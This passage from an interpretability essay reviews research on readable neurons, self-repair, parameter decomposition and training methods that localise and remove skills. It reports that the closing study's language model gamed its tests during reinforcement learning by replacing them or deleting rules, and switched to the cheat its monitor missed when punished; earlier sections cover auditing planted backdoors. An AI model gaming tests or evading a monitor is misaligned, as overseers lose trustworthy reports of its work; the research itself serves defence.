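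This overlap becomes extensive with even a modest number of facts. If 100 facts use ten neurons each, and the model has 200 neurons for them, each neuron serves five facts on average. Even if all 200 neurons had clear meanings, the neurons used for one fact would also be used for several others. Interpreting the cat-and-car neuron as responding to V shapes has the same limitation. It gives the neuron one meaning, but if the classifier uses V shapes to recognise both cats and cars, training that removed the neuron's contribution to one could damage the other.

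Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the essay partly on these grounds. Hindustan Times reports his example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons would be readable, but neither description would mention the plan. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, so describing every neuron would still leave nearly all possible interactions unchecked.

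Nanda also thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his view that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The companion paper, which came out after this criticism, partly avoids the problem of definition. Tigges and colleagues observe that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what an observer counts as one concept, so they mainly measure its roles in circuits and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. This measure is better for studying hidden functions because it allows a neuron with one apparent theme to have several roles. By using it, they also concede that the evidence does not quite support the claim "one neuron, one meaning".

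Cammarata proposes to address the problem of combinations by mapping the whole network. He compares interpretation to a crossword, in which each solved clue narrows the possible answers to the others. If researchers know what most neurons do and how they are connected, a neuron for socks that feeds into a plan should look out of place. He hopes this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that hope highly speculative.

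Even with a complete map, someone would have to decide where one function ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) set out to explain circuits as units that compete to survive gradient descent, much as organisms do under natural selection. It concludes that defining a circuit is the harder problem and comes first, because the theory's predictions depend on that definition. It suggests working backwards by looking for parts that training tends to keep or discard together. Readable neurons would help with that search, but a list of their meanings wouldn't show how parts change together.

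### Looking for something hidden

Readable neurons can already help find planted functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models included some with planted backdoors and some with emergent misalignment. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour and showed that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

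They also examined models that other researchers had made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Where the unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. This agrees with Deeb and Roger's retraining results and adds evidence from inside the network that the knowledge was suppressed.

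An auditor who compares a model with its earlier version knows where to look, because most of the network has barely changed. If a function arose during the original training, the auditor has no such comparison and would have to find the function among all the other neurons, including those nobody understands yet.

For that purpose, even a small unexplained share matters. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million feed-forward neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Arora's team needed only about 100 neurons to control subject–verb agreement. The poles that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand could hold hundreds of circuits of that size. Nothing suggests that they do, and better tools may explain some of these poles. But a function that almost never runs is hard to describe from its effects on ordinary text, so it is more likely than a common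 one to go unexplained.

A random sample of neurons can also easily miss a small function. If a hidden function used 100 of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 85% of the time. Such a sample can give a good estimate of how many neurons are readable, but it is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

Olah has suggested that the problem could be much larger than a few per cent. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his remark that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The recent results on neurons make this somewhat less likely for the parts of a network that are strongly active on ordinary text, but they provide much less evidence about weaker activity or untested text.

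The choice of text also matters for neurons that have a clear description. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying a network's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A neuron can have a single clear job in one collection of text and a second job in another. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. In their corpus of 10 billion tokens, a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens would appear about 10,000 times. An analyst could still overlook it if the neuron fired more strongly for its usual reason, and a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the corpus wouldn't appear at all.

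The connections are present whether or not the trigger appears. If a neuron for an odd phrase has a large weight to neurons for sabotage, a researcher who knows what the neurons mean could notice the connection without running the model on that phrase. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that use the weights of fine-tuned models to find planted behaviour. The search would be much harder if the behaviour depended on thousands of small weights, each too weak to stand out.

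## Cutting one skill out of a trained network

Knowing which neurons take part in a function may not be enough to separate that function from the rest of the network. Separating it requires a functional boundary, a line around part of the network with one function inside and the others outside. One way to look for such a boundary is to try to remove every skill but one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, partly because a model with fewer abilities might be cheaper to run and less dangerous.

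### Keeping one skill and discarding another

They started with small networks whose skills they had defined themselves. The input was a string of zeros and ones, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Six control digits each selected a different group of three positions, and when several were on, the network had to count the ones in all their groups together. The team trained the networks on six simple skills, one for each group, and two compound skills. Skill A combined the first three groups, and skill B the other three. A and B had no positions in common, so a network could in principle have handled them with separate neurons.

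The trained networks mostly didn't keep the skills separate. The team measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on A, then pruned the neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least. Accuracy on A soon fell, but retraining on A for 1,000 steps restored it even after fairly heavy pruning. That is too few steps to learn A from scratch, so part of what the network used for A must have survived. Even when the team pruned as much as it could without permanently losing A, a little retraining often brought back part of B. Some neurons mattered for most of the skills, including skills that used different positions.

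Michaud and colleagues call skills like these nonlocal, because no set of neurons contains one skill and nothing else. The overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning for A did remove B permanently. The task can therefore be learned without the two skills sharing neurons, but the ordinary loss gives no advantage to networks that separate them.

The team then added a penalty that does. It trained the networks further on A alone, with an extra term in the loss called a group lasso:

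penalty = λ · Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

The sum runs over all the neurons, and the square root is the length of a neuron's weight vector. Weight decay weakens as a weight shrinks, but the group lasso pulls on a neuron equally hard at any length, so it can bring the whole neuron to zero. If the neuron helps with A, the gradient from the loss on A opposes this pull. The training data no longer includes B, so no gradient opposes the pull on neurons that only B uses. B can also fade from neurons that A keeps. If such a neuron has length r, plain gradient descent shrinks any weight that only B uses by a fraction η·λ/r at each step, where η is the learning rate.

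After 10,000 steps with the penalty, the team could prune more neurons without losing A, and it could not recover B at any level of pruning. So training can remove an unwanted skill, even one that shares neurons with a wanted skill, if the loss includes a penalty for using neurons. But the method also removes everything that the new training data leaves out. To remove only one skill from a language model, a developer would need data that covered all the others.

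Skills can also depend on each other. In a related experiment with longer inputs, 27 of 40 networks learned a compound skill when the data also included the simple skills it was built from, but none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples when the data included only the compound skill. A network that learned the compound skill through the simple ones probably still uses them, so a developer can't remove the simple skills and keep the compound one.

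Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron and each number in the residual stream mattered for Python, deleted the least important ones, and retrained the model on Python. For comparison, they also tried deleting parts at random, which did more damage at first, but after enough retraining the two models did equally well. When the model pruned by importance had returned to its original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

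This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, but there are other possible explanations. The estimated effects of deleting numbers from the residual stream were almost unrelated to the real effects (a correlation of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.80 for neurons), so the residual-stream half of the "targeted" pruning was close to random. Retraining may also have rebuilt whatever the random deletions destroyed. The team used a simple pruning method and didn't test whether the specialised language models had lost their other skills.

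### Self-repair

Pruning methods of this kind rely on ablation or an estimate of it, and ablation can give misleading results when other parts of the network change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The paper measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can change in response.

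For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. The team named the first reaction after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The general term for this kind of compensation is self-repair.

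The two reactions have different implications for someone who wants to remove a function. Suppose part P adds 1 point to the score of an answer, but ablating P lowers the score by only 0.3. A later part, Q, might be a backup that adds 0.7 only when P is gone, or an eraser that normally cancels 0.7 of P's contribution and stops when P is gone.

| What the researcher ablates | Change in score if Q is a backup | Change in score if Q is an eraser |
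|---|---|---|
| P | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Q | 0 | +0.7 |
| P and Q | −1 | −0.3 |

Ablating P alone gives the same result in both cases. If Q is an eraser, P contributed only 0.3 overall. If Q is a backup, P supplied the full point, but P looks fairly unimportant and Q looks inactive. With a perfect backup, ablating either one alone changes nothing. Ablating both reveals the backup, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has almost half a million pairs to test.

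Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and gave the right token a higher score than before the ablation. The neurons that contributed most to the repair also varied by token. For one head, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

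Some self-repair is a side effect of ablation. Before a language model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later part of the model has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

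It isn't obvious why training would produce the rest, since nobody ablates a model's layers during training. Some researchers had suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, but McGrath's model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, which would make backups useful. Rushing and Nanda lean towards the idea that each layer corrects errors left by earlier layers. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job. On this account, the backup isn't spare capacity, because it does the same job on other texts. Some basic heads don't seem to have backups, so this idea can't explain every case.

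Neighbouring layers also correct each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

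In Llama 3.1, doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the team removed the contribution, the next layer often pushed in its direction instead, as in self-repair. This pattern was absent early in the training of three OLMo models and grew stronger later, despite weight decay. Having one layer partly delete what the previous layer wrote seems wasteful, and the team doesn't know whether this helps the model or is a consequence of its architecture.

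### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

If skills overlap on neurons, they might still be separable in some other way. Parameter decomposition looks for a way to write the weights themselves as a sum of simple components, of which the network needs only a few on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each table of weights W as

W ≈ Σ u·vᵀ

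Each component has two lists of numbers, u and v. It multiplies each incoming number by the matching entry in v, adds up the products, and multiplies u by the sum. With v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), the input (3, 1) gives a sum of 4 and an output of (8, 0). The input (1, −1) gives a sum of 0, so removing the component wouldn't change the network's output on that input. A component can involve every neuron in a layer, and two components can use the same neurons.

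Many different sums add up to the same W. To choose one, the method trains a second, small network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. It then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the components and the predicted importances together to meet three goals:

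- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network's output stays the same whatever values r takes.
- The importances are as low as possible.

The random shrinking makes this a stricter test than ordinary ablation. If two neurons' contributions always cancel, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so they look unused. Random shrinking will sometimes shrink one and not the other, which changes the output, so the method counts both as important. It also can't label both a part and its backup as unimportant, because some values of r would nearly remove the two together.

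Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose structure they knew. In the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* with five features in two dimensions, it recovered the five features' directions almost exactly. A harder test used a network that handled 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The test was useful because the functions shared neurons, although the network's apparent success came from a side effect of its design. The method split the incoming weights into 100 components, one for each function and each spread over many neurons, so it could separate the functions in the weights even though they shared neurons.

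The method found no such boundaries in the outgoing weights, which formed a single block that served all 100 functions. An earlier method from the same line of research had split this block into about 100 parts, but Bushnaq and colleagues now attribute the split to a badly chosen setting. So even in a toy model, a decomposition can show boundaries that aren't there.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version of this method to a small four-layer language model with 67 million weights. This version shrinks components at random and also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. It produced about 10,000 components that were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many were active on recognisable kinds of text, and those in attention layers often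 spanned several heads.

The team measured how well the model predicted text with different parts of the decomposition in place. The last column shows how much of the original training run it took to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
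| Only the important components | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The important components preserve most of what the model does, but the rest clearly contribute something. In the deliberate search for damage, the damaged model's predictions were still somewhat like the original's after 20 rounds, with a divergence of 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 rounds the divergence was 40. The team would like a sturdier decomposition but doesn't think it should withstand every possible attack. For example, if 10,000 unimportant components each move some score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, their effects cancel, but deleting only the 5,000 that lower the score raises it by 50. Each component is nearly irrelevant by itself, so whether it lies outside a function is partly a matter of degree.

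The team tested whether they could change one behaviour by editing a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training, but it also changed other predictions somewhat. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The team says it picked this case because a few components, including six in the same table of weights, seemed to deal only with emoticons.

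Other behaviours are less self-contained. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the components that lead the model to choose "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One pathway carries gender information from "princess", and another responds to the verb "lost" and favours object pronouns in general. Deleting the second pathway to change this sentence would probably affect many other sentences.

The method is also poorly suited to finding functions that almost never run. Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. A component that the model needs fully on one token in ten million would fall below that threshold. Its weights would still be in the decomposition, either in a component counted as dead or in the small remainder that the components don't capture, but nothing would identify them as a function.

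### The same picture from two different networks

Parameter decomposition assumes that a trained network has separable mechanisms. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that gradient descent tends to produce networks without them. They call a network's internal organisation fractured if disconnected pieces handle the same concept, such as one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind the person.

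Fracture and entanglement would both make a skill hard to cut out. Deleting one piece of a fractured skill leaves the other pieces working, and deleting an entangled skill damages something else in the network.

Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Drawing each neuron's activity as an image in the same way shows how the network builds up the picture. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they found interesting and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them, adding neurons and connections as it went. Nobody had set a target picture.

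One network evolved on Picbreeder draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers, and used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The neurons in the evolved network built the picture from orderly parts such as symmetrical shapes, while those in the trained network were disorganised. The team also found that varying the weights of evolved networks was far more likely to change a meaningful aspect of the picture and leave the rest coherent than varying the weights of trained ones.

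This proves that a network's output doesn't determine its internal organisation. It is much weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because the two networks differ in more than the algorithm that set their weights. The evolved network grew from a simple one and kept early regularities as it became more complex. Visitors also kept choosing pictures whose variations were interesting, which favoured networks that vary coherently. The other network had a fixed size and a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent might do better if researchers used it differently, and that evolution towards a fixed target would probably produce disorganised networks too.

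The task also puts little pressure on a network to develop an orderly structure. A network that only has to reproduce one picture never has to handle a new case, so it can use a patchwork of special rules without penalty. A language model constantly gets new text, and a mechanism that works in many contexts can lower its loss more than a separate rule for each. The modular addition network, for example, ended up with one general method. Kumar and colleagues describe the comparison with language models as a rough analogy.

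Michaud's networks provide independent evidence of entanglement, since unrelated skills shared neurons. The evidence for fracture in language models is less direct. Self-repair shows that several heads can sometimes do the same job, as one would expect if a model had redundant copies of a mechanism. But overlapping heads could also come from repeated correction, and they don't show that the model lacks a common concept behind them.

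### What a list of features leaves out

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a complete list of a model's features and their meanings would fully describe the model. If this were true, someone looking for a hidden function could check the list for anything suspicious.

The modular addition network shows one problem with this. A researcher could list 113 features, one for each number the network can receive, and the list would correctly label the network's internal state on every input. But it would leave out the features' arrangement around circles, which makes addition possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, criticises feature-based methods for ignoring this kind of geometry.

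The length of the list can also depend on the tool that produced it. Suppose a layer only rotates its input by a fixed angle. A tool that looks for sparse features could describe this with ten features, each for a different range of inputs, or with 1,000 narrower ones. The longer list would fit better and have fewer features active at a time, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every input. Bushnaq and colleagues tested a similar case by inserting a layer that passed its input through unchanged. Their method found only as many components as the layer had dimensions, even when it was allowed to use more.

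Some activity may have no lasting meaning, because each layer may remove part of what the previous one wrote. A feature found at one layer could then be a tentative interpretation that the next layer removes. Patrawala and colleagues give the example of the digits "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might represent them as belonging to the hundreds, the thousands or the millions, and the next might use the context to remove the wrong options. They haven't tested this interpretation. If it is right, a list of features made from one layer would mix interpretations the network keeps with ones it later removes. McGrath and colleagues raise a related difficulty with layers that erase earlier contributions, since these respond to the model's own calculations and may have no clear meaning in terms of the text.

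A description can match a model on every tested input and still be wrong about how it works. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for each training example, whose weights are chosen to give the right output. It would reproduce the model perfectly on those examples, but as a lookup table it would predict nothing about a new input. Their method rules out this particular table by requiring that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. They acknowledge that the method still doesn't explain how the components interact, so their diagrams of information flow can't replace the model's computation.

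Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and say that it otherwise couldn't be divided into functional units. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether the most capable models do. If a model's general ability comes from a large collection of specialised circuits, developers should in principle be able to extract some and leave out others. If it comes mostly from one general algorithm, the model could produce harmful and useful plans by applying that algorithm to different goals, and removing the algorithm to prevent the harmful plans would also prevent the useful ones.

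## Networks trained so that their parts come apart

Michaud's networks mostly mixed their skills because the ordinary loss did not reward keeping them separate. Developers can train networks to keep their functions more separate by controlling which weights each example changes, or by leaving a network so few connections that its functions have little chance to mix.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

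In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control where a network learns something by blocking part of the gradient. The forward pass stays the same, so every example still runs through the whole network. In the backward pass, a mask multiplies the error signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the example, usually 0 or 1. A zero stops the example from changing the weights behind that point. If all examples of an unwanted function can change only certain weights, a developer can delete those weights after training.

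Suppose two neurons both output 1 whenever an unwanted function runs. Their outgoing weights, a and b, start at 0 and have to add up to 1. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting b removes only half of the function. If a mask lets these examples change only b, then b rises to 1 and a stays at 0, so deleting b removes the whole function.

The method can also work when some examples have no label. Once b has reached 1, an unlabelled example of the function produces no error, so it doesn't change a either. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is only partial if the unlabelled examples arrive early. If half of the examples are unlabelled and mixed with the others from the start, a ends at one third.

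Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights that writes children's stories. They wanted to remove what it had learned from stories containing words such as "tree" or "forest", which made up 20% of the training data. They added extra neurons, routed the updates from selected words in those stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, leaving them out of the training data made the removal hardest to reverse. When some had no label, routing removed more than leaving out only the labelled ones. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

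In a model with 700 million weights, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they had evidently been used for general text too. The loss increase was larger on virology than on web text only after the team had retrained the model for 32 steps on web text and then briefly on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. Almost all of the virology increase remained when the team left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect extended beyond those tokens.

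### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves one attention head and 64 neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge, and treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
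- Text labelled as wanted runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The earlier method blocked the error signal, which also distorted the gradients of weights further back. Selective gradient masking computes the full gradient and then discards the part for the protected weights.

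The team first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights, trained on stories in English and Spanish. To measure leakage, they calculated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish text equally well. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the network trained on 144 million tokens of it without any masking. It learned about as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. By the same measure, a filter leaks 100% of the text it misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The method also made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model's English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data 80% of the way through its training.

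The other test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. A classifier labelled whole articles by subject, so some biology remained in articles labelled as other subjects. Masking removed more biology knowledge than a filter that dropped the biology articles, and more than a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Masking reduced general knowledge by as much as losing 5% or 6% of the training compute would (the paper gives both figures).

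Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on text that was half biology, until each predicted biology as well as a model that had learned it normally. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps, and the model trained without biology articles took 325. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger found easy to reverse, took only 50. The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the amount in the original data. This is good evidence that the masked model's remaining weights lacked most of the biology knowledge.

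Masking's small lead over the weaker filter is less convincing, because the masked model was slightly worse in general. When the team compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages. The team also measured only how well the models predicted text, which may not show whether a dangerous ability is gone.

Larger models have since given similar results. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In a model with 800 million weights and complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data. A simpler method also worked about as well. The team trained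 a model on everything except the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject.

When half of the data had no labels, routing did better than filtering and the add-ons. With routing, performance on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, compared with 85% for the other two methods. Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language, which it also learns from other text, so the 60% doesn't mean that most of the specialist knowledge survived.

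The isolation was also deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-weight model, half of the batches on the four subjects changed the shared weights as well as the module, because stricter isolation makes the model worse at the subject when the module is on. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate two capabilities that overlap substantially. Cloud and colleagues give the example of general biology, which includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

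### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. Unlike gradient routing, their method doesn't require anyone to name a function and label examples of it. After every AdamW step, the procedure keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and shrinks during the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can return if a later step makes it large enough to be among those kept.

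Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons uses up connections needed elsewhere, so the limit favours compact circuits.

To find the circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it while every other component stayed fixed at its average output. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections, and it works as follows:

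1. At the opening mark, two neurons in an early layer respond. A "detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. A "classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector's output to find the position of the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's output from there to the end of the quoted text.
4. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

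Even this circuit is connected to the rest of the network. Its four main parts have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code. Deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on those components. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that signal, so the team predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

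Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little when most of the entries are zero. The procedure also leaves many dead neurons, even though the team made it keep at least four weights per neuron. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other work. Wider models were more capable and had smaller circuits, but the team struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this limit and the extra compute as obstacles.

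Researchers can also impose sparsity on a model that has already been trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to the attention heads of GPT-2 and found that the new circuits overlapped only partly with the old ones. The extra training had reorganised the computation, so the simpler circuits aren't evidence that the original model already had clean boundaries between its parts.

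### How much of the difference comes from the measurement?

The 16-fold difference depends partly on how Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size, which is mainly by counting its connections (the non-zero weights between its components). If ten neurons feed ten others, an ordinary network has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one might have five. The sparse circuit would look 20 times smaller even if both used the same number of neurons. Many of the extra connections may do nothing useful, since Anthropic describes large weights in ordinary networks between parts that never interact on real data.

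The search for circuits can also find a circuit that the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the experiment but counted components instead of connections. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The difference in circuit size therefore doesn't come only from counting connections.

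The replication then used a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit by choosing what to delete.

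Even on a sensible task, the search often found circuits that used the wrong rule. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person. That shortcut always fails on sentences with two men or two women. The full model was right on 81% of these, so it can't have relied on the shortcut, yet many searches found circuits that failed on nearly all of them.

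These results may exaggerate the problem for the original study. The replication set the outputs of deleted components to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. According to the post, using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 components for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The post's stated conclusion is that the evidence counts against the search method and has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

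Comparisons between circuits can be just as fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained ordinary and sparse models to predict steps in simple proofs. The two kinds of model seemed to use many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply with random tie-breaking.

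Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where it didn't undid at most 25%. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed.

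| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. The sparse one has 1.6 times as many weights as the other with a rule that passes the easier test, and 6.4 times as many with a rule that passes the stricter one. Its advantage holds under a different method, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test.

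A test of single weights also favours sparse models. In an ordinary network, many weights contribute to each function, so removing one rarely has an effect large enough to describe. The functions could still be separable in other ways. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, could separate a toy network's functions in the incoming weights but not in the neurons. Arora and colleagues used about 100 neurons to control a grammatical choice in an ordinary model, which also suggests that functions in ordinary networks overlap less than the 16-fold figure implies. Sparse training probably keeps functions more separate, but how much more is still unclear.

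### The same neurons without routing

Circuit size doesn't matter if researchers delete part of a network and watch what the model does. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare routing directly with ordinary training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to submit a solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by removing a rule from the test or replacing the test with one that always passes. An automatic monitor could detect only the replaced tests.

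The team added two groups of neurons to every layer and planned to delete one of them after training. Training on answers that the monitor flagged could change only the group due for deletion, while training on other answers changed both groups. The team also trained the group they meant to keep on separate coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

Before the deletion, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before the reinforcement learning. When the team added the same neurons but let every answer change both groups, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion. Punishing the model for flagged answers stopped it from replacing the test, but it then removed a rule from the test on about 26% of attempts, which the monitor couldn't detect.

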